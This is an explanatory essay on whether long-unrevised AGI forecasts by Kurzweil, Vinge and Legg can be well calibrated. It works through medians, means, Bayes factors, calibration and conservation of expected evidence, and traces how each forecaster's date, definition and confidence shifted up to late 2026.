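# Whether an AGI date that is never revised can be well calibrated

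## What is a fixed AGI date, and what would it mean for one to be well calibrated?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Researchers have been guessing the year it will arrive for as long as the field has existed, and most who guess more than once change the year. A fixed date is a forecast whose year stays the same each time its author repeats it. Ray Kurzweil, Vernor Vinge and Shane Legg each made a well-known one.

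Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who now works at Google, forecast in 1999 that computers would match human intelligence in every domain by 2029, according to a 2024 profile in TIME. In April 2026 he told a conference in San Francisco that AGI may be vaguely defined but would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest, according to a Seoul newspaper (이, 2026, *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*).

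Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented *Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Legg co-founded DeepMind and is now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. In his December 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he put the expected arrival of roughly human-level AGI at 2028. He was still "comfortable" with 2028 in September 2026, CNA reported.

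The 1990s were a slump that researchers call an AI winter. Ben Goertzel, one of the few people then working toward general AI, recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that anyone who talked about building thinking machines was considered a "nutcase". When Legg first named his date, the prevailing view was that AGI was 50 to 100 years away, if it came at all, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). Then came a decade of deep learning (large neural networks trained on large amounts of data), followed by language models that write prose and computer code. Other forecasters revised their dates considerably in response. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, went from "five to 10 years away" in December 2025 to about 2030 in May 2026, and then to 2028 or 2029 that autumn, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could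 arrive by 2028* (2026).

It is puzzling that three forecasters kept naming the same year through decades of good and bad news about AI. In late November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that one of them, Legg, had changed his forecast after about seventeen years with 2028 as his headline date, raising his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent.

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising the breakthrough "in thirty years" for thirty years. Each time such a promise is repeated, the predicted date moves later, so it never arrives. Vinge gave actual years so that nobody could accuse him of doing the same.

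### A year is a summary of a probability distribution

An AGI date such as 2028 summarizes a forecaster's probability distribution over many years, with perhaps some probability on 2026, some on 2035, and a little on 2060. Statisticians have several ways to reduce a distribution to a single year, and these give different answers when the distribution is skewed. Forecasts of AGI's arrival are nearly always skewed, because AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late.

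Suppose a forecaster gives each entry in this list a 10% chance of being the year AGI arrives, so repeated years are more likely: 2024, 2025, 2025, 2025, 2027, 2027, 2028, 2030, 2033, 2036. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2025. The median, with half the probability on either side, is 2027. The mean, the average of all ten entries, is 2028. If the last entry changes from 2036 to 2056, the mean rises to 2030 but the mode and median don't change. A forecaster who became more worried about a long delay would therefore revise a mean date but could honestly repeat a median one.

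Legg's forecast has this shape. In 2009 he wrote that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years, and that when he worked out his beliefs more carefully he found a mode of about 2025 and a mean of 2028. He said that he had not become more pessimistic. The probability he gave to the years from 2030 to 2040 raised the mean. He also gave a 90 per cent region, the span of years to which he assigned a 90 per cent probability, of 2018 to 2036.

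These figures are consistent with one another. Legg later described his distribution as log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution with parameters μ and σ has mode e^(μ−σ²), median e^μ and mean e^(μ+σ²/2). Counting from the start of 2010, a mode of 15 years and a mean of 18 years give σ² ≈ 0.12 and a median of about 17 years, or about 2027. The narrowest interval containing 90 per cent of the probability runs from 2018 to about 2037, within a year or so of the range he gave.

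Legg's 2009 forecast of 2028 was thus a mean, and the matching median was about a year earlier. By March 2024 he was describing 2028 as the 50-50 point, which makes it a median. On the curve above, 2028 alone has about a 6% probability, so it matters whether "by 2028" means before the year begins or before it ends. Reports of his forecast use both "by" and "before".

Kurzweil's and Vinge's years are a different kind of summary. Kurzweil's "by 2029 at the latest" gives the late end of a distribution but not its middle. Vinge's 2030 is the late end of a window, with no probability attached. If he centred his beliefs in that window, his median was about 2017 or 2018, and most of the probability he assigned was to years that have already passed without AGI. People often quote the three dates side by side, which makes them look much more alike than they are.

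### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Bayes' rule describes how a credence should change with new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds, where a credence of 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1 and one of 75 per cent is odds of 3 to 1. In this form,

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

A claim's prior odds are its odds before taking the evidence into account, and its posterior odds are its odds afterward. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

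In November, for example, Legg raised his credence from 50 to 65 per cent. His odds went from 1 to 65/35, or about 1.86, so the Bayes factor must also have been about 1.86. In his judgement, then, whatever he had learned since he was last at 50 per cent was nearly twice as likely if AGI comes before 2028 as if it does not. Results with a 65 per cent chance of appearing in the first case and a 35 per cent chance in the second would give this Bayes factor. Inc. Russia reported the change alongside a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics that month, many of which nobody had yet checked independently.

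This fairly modest evidence was enough to move him fifteen points. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 1 leaves the credence unchanged, and a factor below 1 lowers it. Factors from separate pieces of evidence multiply, provided that each is calculated given the earlier evidence. A person who holds 50 per cent on "AGI by 2028" in 2010 and again in 2025 is therefore committed to a combined factor of roughly 1 for everything learned in between. If a year of startling progress has a factor of 2, disappointments with a combined factor of one half must offset it. The passing of time without AGI is also evidence, so its factor belongs in the product.

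### What calibration asks for

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 50 per cent chance, about half of them happen, and when she gives them a 90 per cent chance, about nine in ten do. Discrimination is the separate skill of giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so her forecasts do not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

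The definition of calibration does not require a forecaster to revise a forecast. If Legg had put 50 per cent on hundreds of unrelated events, never revised those forecasts, and seen half of the events occur on time, he would be well calibrated. But a forecaster who never revises risks poor discrimination, which means being worse at telling apart events that will happen from events that will not. People usually know much more about whether a deadline will be met two years before it than eighteen years before it, and a forecaster who uses that knowledge will usually have moved up or down from 50 per cent with two years left.

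Under this definition, how much a miss counts against a forecaster depends on the probability he gave. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #194*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, that events come later than the median half the time even when the distribution is well calibrated and always up to date. If 2028 passes without AGI, that will be unremarkable for someone who said 50 per cent, as Legg once did. A sceptic who gave AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by each man's date would have given a miss a 90 per cent chance. Legg formerly gave it 50 per cent, so a miss would favour the sceptic over him by a Bayes factor of 1.8. If Kurzweil's "certainly" means 99 per cent, the factor against him would be 90.

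Calibration concerns frequencies, so assessing it requires many forecasts. Besides his AGI date, Kurzweil has made other forecasts whose dates have passed. According to TIME, he correctly predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human chess player before the end of the century, but wrongly expected speech-to-text to dominate writing by 2009. It is harder to determine how much such a record helps in judging a single date for AGI.

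A well-calibrated distribution needs the right width as well as the right middle, and the width was the first thing a reader challenged in Legg's 2009 post. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on the future of AI, asked in the comments whether people with similar intelligence and knowledge of AI and neuroscience would make similar predictions. He thought they would not, so putting 90 per cent on an eighteen-year window required a good explanation of why the others disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and also thought about exponential growth in computing. The few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he conceded that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist who disagreed strongly, especially with the 90 per cent. Legg said he hoped Tenenbaum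 was right but doubted that cognitive science would help much in building AGI.

Shulman had the better argument in that exchange, and it did not depend on 2028 being wrong, because a forecast can be badly overconfident even if its central date is sensible. It was enough that informed people disagreed by more than the width of Legg's window, and that Legg discounted their views because they did not share his approach.

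### Three ways to keep the same year

One explanation for an unchanged date is that the forecast was robust, meaning that the evidence, weighed properly, did not favour a change. News that a forecaster already expects has a Bayes factor close to 1, so it should barely move the forecast. In a 2009 post, Legg anticipated much of the next decade's progress. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020, and guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models powerful enough to play the part of the brain's cortex in an AGI. Someone who holds such a view and watches it come true on schedule has no reason to shorten the forecast, even if the progress astonishes everyone else.

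The rival explanation for an unchanged date is anchoring, which means staying near an earlier number whatever the evidence shows. An anchored forecaster discounts good and bad news alike and can usually find a reason each year why the old number still looks about right. Publicity makes this worse, because a date that has become part of someone's reputation is harder to change. An anchored record and a robust one look identical from outside, because both repeat the same year. To tell them apart, one has to examine the evidence and how the forecaster handled it.

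The year may also have stayed the same while the event being forecast changed. In 2009 Legg was forecasting "roughly human level AGI". More recently he has given a 50 per cent chance by 2028 to "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. If the older phrase meant full AGI, his forecast has slipped to somewhere between 2031 and 2034, but if it meant an ordinary person's abilities, it has not changed. Similarly, Kurzweil forecast in 1999 that machines would match people in every domain by 2029, but in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* 2029 was the year a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires conversing well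 enough to be taken for a person.

The spread may also have changed. By 2011 Legg was giving 2018, 2028 and 2050 as his 10, 50 and 90 per cent points. Two years earlier his 90 per cent region had ended at 2036, which left at most a 10 per cent chance for all later years. In 2011 he gave a 10 per cent chance to the years after 2050 alone. Either he had come to think slow progress was more likely, or he hadn't considered either set of numbers very carefully. The headline year doesn't reflect this change.

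### None of the dates has come due

In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the company's new model GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that there were trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test Brockman had cited, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had argued in 2023 that the language models of that year already qualified as AGI, as Musser relates.

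Legg predicted in his 2009 post that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did. In September 2026 he himself said it was premature to declare it achieved. Under the test he has proposed, as The Decoder describes it, a system would have to pass a broad suite of typical human cognitive tasks, and then teams with full access to it would have to search for months without finding a weak point. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, AGI arrived inside the window Legg gave in 2009 and two years before his mode, and Kurzweil's "by 2029" has already come true. If Walsh is right, both forecasts are still open. Vinge's is open on either view, because he forecast an intelligence greater than ours.

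## What did Legg, Kurzweil and Vinge say, and did their dates really stay the same?

The dates have been steady. Vinge stood by his range in 2003, and in 2026 Kurzweil was still repeating 2029 and Legg 2028. Their confidence and their predictions of what would arrive in those years have varied much more.

Most of the record is in the forecasters' own words. The blogger Al Fin quoted Legg's forecast at length in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), the same month Legg posted it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned Legg about the date in October 2023, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. The mathematician Hannah Fry asked him again in December 2025, in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast. Kurzweil's clearest statement is an email that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2024) published on his blog. Vinge's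 statements are in his original essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), and in *Technological Singularity*, a reprint that includes comments he added in 2003.

| When | Who | Date and probability | What was to arrive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Vinge | "surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030"; no probability | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes | Vinge |
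| 1999 | Kurzweil | By 2029; no probability | Computers that match human intelligence in every domain | TIME |
| 2003 | Vinge | The same range, still "reasonable" | The same | *Technological Singularity* |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | 2029; no probability | A machine that passes the Turing test | His book *The Singularity Is Near* |
| December 2009 | Legg | Mode 2025, mean 2028; 90% between 2018 and 2036 | "Roughly human level AGI" | His blog; Al Fin |
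| 2011 | Legg | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050, barring catastrophe | Human-level machine intelligence | A written interview |
| End of 2011 | Legg | "Unchanged": log-normal, mode 2025, mean 2028, barring something like a nuclear war | Human-level AGI | His blog, quoted by Patel |
| October 2023 | Legg | 50% by 2028 | A machine that can do the cognitive things people typically can | Patel |
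| June 2024 | Kurzweil | By 2029, "not revised"; no probability | AI that can do any cognitive task an educated human can | Marcus |
| December 2025 | Legg | 50% by 2028 | Minimal AGI, with full AGI three to six years later | Google DeepMind |
| April 2026 | Kurzweil | Certainly, by 2029 at the latest | AGI, which he called vaguely defined | A Seoul newspaper |
| September 2026 | Legg | "Comfortable" with 50% by 2028 | Minimal AGI | CNA |
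| Late November 2026 | Legg | 65% before 2028 | AGI | Inc. Russia |

### Which year counts as the forecast?

When Legg published his forecast, Al Fin headlined it "2025!" and gave Legg's range as 2025 to 2028. In Legg's distribution, 2025 was the mode and 2028 the mean. Since then, Legg and his interviewers have mostly quoted 2028. By Legg's own standard, 2025 has passed without AGI. If he had kept quoting 2025, the most likely year, people would now be calling the same distribution a miss.

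Vinge's essay also contains more than one date. Writing in March 1993, he predicts in the abstract that we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", or by 2023. The body gives the window that ends in 2030. He later writes that he would be more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty, and twenty years from 1993 is 2013. These dates are roughly consistent if he expected the event some time in the 2010s and allowed for delays. People quote 2030, the only one of the three still in the future.

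The remark about twenty years also appears in *Technological Singularity*, the text with the 2003 comments, where it would point to 2023. Vinge probably never edited the sentence, but it is still a small example of the sliding promise that Platt had complained about and that Vinge set out to avoid in the same essay.

Kurzweil kept 2029 as his date for AGI in June 2024, although Marcus wrote in an essay that he had postponed it, perhaps to 2032. Marcus based this on Kurzweil's remark to the journalist Steven Levy that matching the best human poets might take longer. Kurzweil emailed Marcus on 22 June to say that he had "not revised and not redefined" his prediction and still expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus corrected the essay. Kurzweil's new book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, came out on 25 June and also gave 2029, so his denial was accurate about the year.

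Legg's and Kurzweil's dates are only a year apart, but Legg did not reach his independently. He told Patel that he formed his beliefs around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which led him to expect that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. Because the two dates share these premises, their agreement adds little to the case for either, and an error in the premises would weaken both.

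### What was supposed to arrive

In 2009 AGI had no agreed definition. Legg told Fry in the Google DeepMind interview that he had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" for a book Goertzel was planning about the old ambition of building thinking machines. A 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security had already used the term, though neither man knew it. Legg meant it as the name of a field of study, but people online began using it for a kind of machine and asking when AGI would arrive. He conceded that perhaps he should have defined it at the start. He added that people whose timelines differ from his are often using a different definition, and that he sometimes agrees with what they expect to happen.

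In October 2023, Legg told Patel that by AGI he meant a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, "possibly more". Two years later he gave Fry the same definition for "minimal AGI", and he described the same two-stage test to both. This counts against reading "minimal AGI" as a lower bar that he adopted later to protect his date. If he did lower the bar, he did so before October 2023.

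What Legg meant in 2009 and 2011 is harder to establish. When Fry asked whether he was still at 50-50 by 2028, he said yes and added that she could see it on his blog from 2009. This implies that the old forecast was always about minimal AGI, but he was recalling it sixteen years later and had an obvious interest in having been consistent. Still, "roughly human level" describes an ordinary person better than Einstein, so the ordinary-person reading is more likely.

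Legg's standard may have become stricter on another point. In the 2011 interview he called "human level" a rather vague term and said that such a machine would no doubt be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. By 2025 his definition excluded any system that failed at even one task that people can typically do. He told Fry that with a lower bar the machine would still fail at things we expect of people, and that with a much higher one many people would not count as generally intelligent. A 2026 language model fits the loose 2011 sense of "human level" much better than the 2025 definition. If Legg meant the loose sense when he first wrote 2028, he has made his forecast harder to satisfy.

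Kurzweil's target has changed more visibly, despite what he told Marcus. In 2005 it was the Turing test, and in 2024 it was any cognitive task an educated human can perform. Conversation is only one of many such tasks, and current systems show how far apart the two standards are. Legg said in December 2025 that these systems already spoke far more languages than any person does, but were poor at learning new skills over time and at reasoning about what they see. A forecast of 2029 could therefore be too late for the Turing test and too early for everything an educated person can do.

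Kurzweil's explanation about poets also resembles what Legg did. Each keeps his year for a lower threshold, a typical or an educated human, and allows extra time for exceptional achievement. That distinction is reasonable, but Kurzweil's 1999 forecast covered every domain, which could be read as including or excluding the best poets. Few people had reason to ask which he meant in 1999, with thirty years to go.

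Vinge forecast the arrival of intelligence greater than ours, which he thought could happen in four ways: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than building artificial intelligence. His forecast could therefore come true without AGI if people with good enough tools became superhuman first. An AGI that only equalled a human would not fulfil the forecast, but Vinge had little doubt that more intelligent machines would soon follow.

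His later comments made it even less clear what would count as the event. The 2003 text distinguishes a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft one, which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) he described a soft takeoff as a transition of years whose exact beginning and end might be "a matter of debate". Everybody would know if a hard takeoff had happened by 2030, but it would be hard to say whether a soft one had missed that deadline.

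### The spread around the date

In the 2011 interview, Legg put his 90 per cent point at 2050, which suggested that he had come to allow for much slower progress than in 2009. But a real change of mind is less likely, because in a post on the last day of that year he said he was again leaving his prediction unchanged, with the same mean and mode as in 2009. Measured from the start of 2012, a log-normal curve with those values reaches 90 per cent at about 2036, 14 years earlier than the date he gave in the interview. Most likely, he had thought much less about the far end of his distribution than about the middle.

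The same post contained a nearer forecast that people rarely repeat. Legg expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. He described a system with basic vision, hearing, movement control and language, all essentially learned, which could also solve a range of simple problems it had not met before. By the end of 2019, when the eight years were up, separate systems had each of these abilities in rudimentary form, but nobody seems to have combined them. The best candidate came in 2022, when DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that handles images, video games and actions. Some readers of the old post saw Gato as a near confirmation, since it was close to the description and somebody could perhaps have built it earlier by trying. Strictly, the forecast was more than two years late. That is a modest error for a prediction made before the deep-learning boom, but it meant a step towards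 AGI had come late, and the 2028 date did not change.

After 2011 Legg's public statements are mostly about the middle of his distribution, and the closest he comes to giving a range is in the 2025 interview. He told Fry that minimal AGI could be one year away or five, and that his guess was about two, which puts it between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, with the middle near the end of 2027. He did not attach probabilities to the outer figures, and people say "it could be five years" without meaning a 90 per cent point. But his upper figure had been 2036 in 2009 and 2050 in the 2011 interview, and someone who still gave serious weight to the late 2030s would hardly have stopped at five years. His distribution had probably become much narrower around the same year.

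Legg's later forecasts also dropped the earlier conditions. The 2011 interviewer asked for probabilities assuming no wars, no disasters, and favourable political and economic development, and Legg's own post excluded events as crazy as a nuclear war. In 2023 and 2025 he gave 50 per cent without any such exclusion. If he had thought in 2011 that there was a one-in-ten chance that the conditions would fail, and that AGI would then not arrive in time, his unconditional probability would have been 45 per cent, so the later 50 per cent would be a slightly bolder claim. The chance that the political condition fails is also no longer remote. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow the release of its most advanced models, and Legg said the idea was "worth considering", CNA reported. Such a slowdown could delay AGI without any catastrophe.

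Vinge gave no percentages, so we have to judge his spread from his wording. "Surprised" suggests a fairly small chance of arrival outside the window. But a few pages later he wrote that maybe it would not happen at all, and he described a case in which computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s. By 2003 he had added what he considered the strongest argument against the whole idea. Even with enough raw computing power, people might never learn to organise the parts into something superhuman, because software projects would grow too complex to manage. He listed progress on large software projects as one of the two most important trends to watch. In the same revised text, he called his time range reasonable.

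A stronger case that the event will never happen should also raise the chance that it doesn't happen by 2030. Vinge may have thought the argument strong only in comparison with weaker ones, or he may have had it in mind from the beginning. He may also have meant the window to apply only if the event is possible, in keeping with his remark that if the singularity can happen, it will. On that last reading, 2030 could pass without the event and not count against his dates, because he never said how likely the event was. He died in March 2024, so we can't ask him which he meant.

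### From the middle of a distribution to a deadline

Legg first gave 2028 as the mean of his distribution, and by 2011 he was also giving it as the median, or 50 per cent point. The change made little numerical difference because the chart he published with his 2009 forecast, as AIgazine describes it, already crossed 50 per cent in the late 2020s. But worries about very long delays move a median much less than a mean, so the change made 2028 easier to keep.

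By 2023 Legg was treating 2028 as a deadline, telling Patel, "I think there's a 50% chance that we have AGI by 2028." He joked that somebody would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, so he evidently meant by the end of 2028. He also said he would not be surprised if AGI had not arrived by then, because research often runs into unexpected problems.

Legg is sometimes more confident about later dates. In the 2025 interview he recalled telling the heads of Britain's leading universities that AGI was coming and that "in 10 years, we're going to have it". He told Fry that full AGI would probably come within a decade. Someone who heard only the talk to the university heads would think Legg was nearly certain of AGI by the mid-2030s, while someone who heard only the interview with Patel would remember a 50 per cent chance by 2028. The two statements are compatible, because a forecaster can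 give AGI a 50 per cent chance by one date and be nearly certain of it by a later one.

Kurzweil's wording went the other way. "By 2029" can mean that 2029 is his best guess or that it is the latest year he thinks plausible, and for most of his career he did not have to choose. In April 2026 he chose the second meaning by saying "at the latest". If 2029 was his best guess in 1999, this was a large revision, since a person who is certain of arrival by 2029 must have a median some way before it. If 2029 was always his outer limit, he changed nothing, but he also never published a central estimate. Either way, he became more emphatic, or at least more explicit, as the year came closer. Twenty-seven years without AGI would by themselves push most forecasters toward later dates, so to become certain he must also have thought that recent progress was very strong evidence.

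### Legg's revision of November 2026

Legg raised his estimate to 65 per cent about ten weeks after saying he was comfortable with 50, the figure he had given since 2011. The evidence for this change is weaker than for his other statements. It comes from an article in the business magazine Inc. Russia that gives the old and new percentages but doesn't quote Legg or mention where he announced the change. The article also omits the word "minimal" before AGI, but the 65 per cent is presumably for minimal AGI, as the 50 per cent was.

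The deadline is less certain. The magazine's Russian phrase would normally mean before the start of 2028, though a writer could easily have used it to translate Legg's usual "by 2028". The two readings imply very different revisions. Suppose Legg had put 50 per cent on AGI by the end of 2028, with arrival equally likely in each remaining month if it had not already happened. At the end of November 2026 he would then have put about 30 per cent on arrival before 2028 began. Moving from 30 to 65 per cent would take evidence more than four times as likely if AGI comes before 2028 as if it does not. If his deadline was still the end of 2028, moving from 50 to 65 per cent would take a factor of only about 1.9. There is no sign that he meant to change the deadline, so the smaller revision is the safer assumption.

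Raising the probability of AGI by a fixed year moves the median earlier, even if the headline year stays the same. Again assuming equal monthly chances, 65 per cent by the end of 2028 puts the median at about April 2028, eight months earlier than before. If the magazine's wording is exact and Legg meant before 2028, the median moves to about August 2027, sixteen months earlier. He can still truthfully say that his forecast is about 2028, as he has since 2009, but his median has changed since September.

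Inc. Russia reported the change alongside several scientific results from the second half of November. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had produced it with the company's Claude model, and it ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT completed independent technical checks by 27 November, and the proof passed the main ones, but the institute that offers a $1 million prize for a proof had not yet accepted the problem as solved. The physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to develop a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity, which other physicists were still debating. The magazine does not claim that these results persuaded Legg.

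If they were, the connection with minimal AGI is indirect. In Legg's scheme, new theories in physics and mathematics belong to full AGI. The weaknesses he listed in December 2025 as separating current systems from minimal AGI were much more ordinary. Systems were bad at picking up new skills over a long period, as anyone starting a job must. They also struggled to tell which of two cars at different distances was bigger, and to count the lines that meet at one point of a diagram. A system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still have these weaknesses. But if systems capable of original mathematics can also help with AI research, researchers might fix the remaining faults faster. Legg had told Fry that he saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing them and that it would take a few years' work, so a reason to expect faster work would also be a reason to raise the probability for 2028.

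## What does conservation of expected evidence require of a forecast held for decades?

Under conservation of expected evidence, a rational forecaster's present credence in a claim equals the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely each is. She may be fairly sure which way the next piece of news will move her credence, but a likely small change in one direction has to balance an unlikely large one in the other.

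Let H be the claim that AGI arrives by some deadline, and let E be a piece of evidence that may turn up before then.

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The top line is true because E either turns up or doesn't. The bottom line rewrites each term using the definition of conditional probability, where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, P(H | E) is also her credence after seeing E. The right-hand side is therefore the weighted average of her two possible future credences, and it equals her credence today.

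Suppose a forecaster gives 50 per cent to AGI by the end of 2028. She also gives a 30 per cent chance to a certain breakthrough this year, which would raise her forecast to 70 per cent. If the year passes without the breakthrough, her forecast must fall to x, where 0.5 = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × x, so x is about 0.41, or 41 per cent. The fall is smaller than the rise would have been because she thought a year without the breakthrough more than twice as likely as a year with it.

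If a forecaster would stay at 50 per cent whether or not the breakthrough happens, she is claiming a Bayes factor of 1, meaning that the breakthrough is equally likely with or without AGI by 2028. The forecaster who would move to 70 per cent with the breakthrough and 41 per cent without it thinks the breakthrough 42 per cent likely if AGI arrives by 2028 and 18 per cent likely if it doesn't, a factor of about 2.3. Conservation of expected evidence also rules out responding to only one outcome, because if the breakthrough would leave a forecaster at 50 per cent, its absence must too. A fast decade can therefore count in favour of a date only if a slow decade would have counted against it.

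### When a credence may stay where it is

A credence may stay the same because no relevant evidence has arrived. If someone tosses a coin and covers it with a cup, a credence of 50 per cent in heads should stay at 50 per cent until somebody lifts the cup. It is hard to argue that no relevant evidence about AI has arrived since the 1990s, if only because each year without AGI is itself some evidence about whether it will arrive by a given deadline.

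Legg could make a weaker version of the argument, that the forecaster expected most of the news. If she gave a development a 90 per cent chance, its arrival can raise her credence from 50 per cent to at most 0.5/0.9, or about 56 per cent, and only if its failure would have lowered her credence to zero. But small confirmations add up. Suppose AGI by the deadline needs five developments, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before. The chance of all five is about 59 per cent, so once they have arrived, a credence that began at 50 per cent should be about 85 per cent. Having expected the news is a good reason to move only a little each time. It justifies not moving at all over a decade only if the forecaster was certain of the news, or would have kept the same credence had it not come.

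Good and bad news may also cancel. Suppose the forecaster in the breakthrough example faces the same test every year for ten years, with a breakthrough 42 per cent likely each year if AGI will arrive by the deadline and 18 per cent likely if it won't. Three breakthroughs in ten years would leave her at 53 per cent, close to where she began. Two would leave her at 25 per cent and four at 79 per cent. By her own probabilities, the chance of exactly three is about 19 per cent. Cancelling is therefore legitimate but takes some luck, and in the other four-fifths of cases she ends the decade at least 24 points from where she started.

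Even in the lucky case, her credence would have changed along the way, to 70 or 41 per cent after one year. Somebody who interviewed her only at the beginning and the end would hear 50 and then 53, and might conclude that nothing had ever changed her mind. Legg gave 50 per cent figures in 2011 and 2023, but his credence could have risen and fallen a good deal in the twelve years between.

Finally, the decisive evidence may come late. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses cases of this kind, such as car accidents. Drivers rarely spend much time thinking they are about to crash, so the probability they give to a crash stays low for the whole journey and then jumps within a split second. He writes that a credence can behave like this only if earlier evidence doesn't reveal what will happen.

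AGI might be like that if it depends on one missing idea that could come to somebody next week or in thirty years. This fits less naturally with the reasoning Kurzweil and Legg gave, which relies on computing power and data growing steadily for decades. If AGI comes that way, people should be able to see it getting closer, and a forecaster should be getting evidence about a 2028 deadline well before 2028.

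### Changes that a forecaster can see coming

A rational person can predict the direction of her next change of mind, though people sometimes say the theorem rules this out. In Carlsmith's example, someone who is 99 per cent sure that a candidate won an election is about to open the newspaper. She should be 99 per cent sure that her credence is about to rise. She can't rationally raise it in advance, because there is also a 1 per cent chance that it will fall to zero, and the two possibilities average out to her current credence.

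If a forecaster expects future evidence to change her credence by some amount on average, she should already have made that change. Suppose that in 2015 she gives 80 per cent to the claim that computers will write fluent essays and working code within ten years, and knows that if she saw this happen, she would put 60 per cent on AGI by 2029. Then her 2015 credence in AGI by 2029 must already be at least 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent. If she says 30 per cent, she has failed to use something she believes.

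Somebody could make money from that failure. In Carlsmith's example, a person thinks that if the next AI model proves alarmingly capable, the chance of an AI catastrophe will be 20 per cent. He therefore agrees that, in that case, he will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, assuming someone could collect. He expects to gain $10. The model appears, it frightens him, and his credence rises to 50 per cent, so he has to sell for $30 a ticket he now values at $50. He had allowed for a model this capable but had misjudged how he would respond to it.

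Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65 per cent. Together these figures implied that when he saw such systems, he would still be about 92 per cent sure that there would be no catastrophe. On reflection he expected to be much less confident than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5 per cent estimate.

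The same arithmetic limits how likely a forecaster can think it is that her credence will rise by a given factor. If she gives probability q to its reaching x times its present value, q times x cannot exceed 1, or her expected future credence would be higher than her present one. So nobody should think it more than 50 per cent likely that her credence will ever double. Someone who put 10 per cent on AGI by 2029 should have given herself at most a 20 per cent chance of ever reaching 50 per cent. People who dismissed near-term AGI ten years ago and now think it as likely as not have either seen something they had considered quite improbable or made Carlsmith's mistake.

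By the same reasoning, Legg's 2009 date already accounted for any boom he foresaw, and the people who rushed to shorten their dates when they first used a chatbot were catching up with him. Carlsmith describes something like this in himself. He knew about the trends in language models and expected them to continue, but his intuitions still shifted when he used one. However, a forecaster who had already counted the boom would have had to move his date later if it had failed to come. Since the boom did come, we can't observe whether he would have done so.

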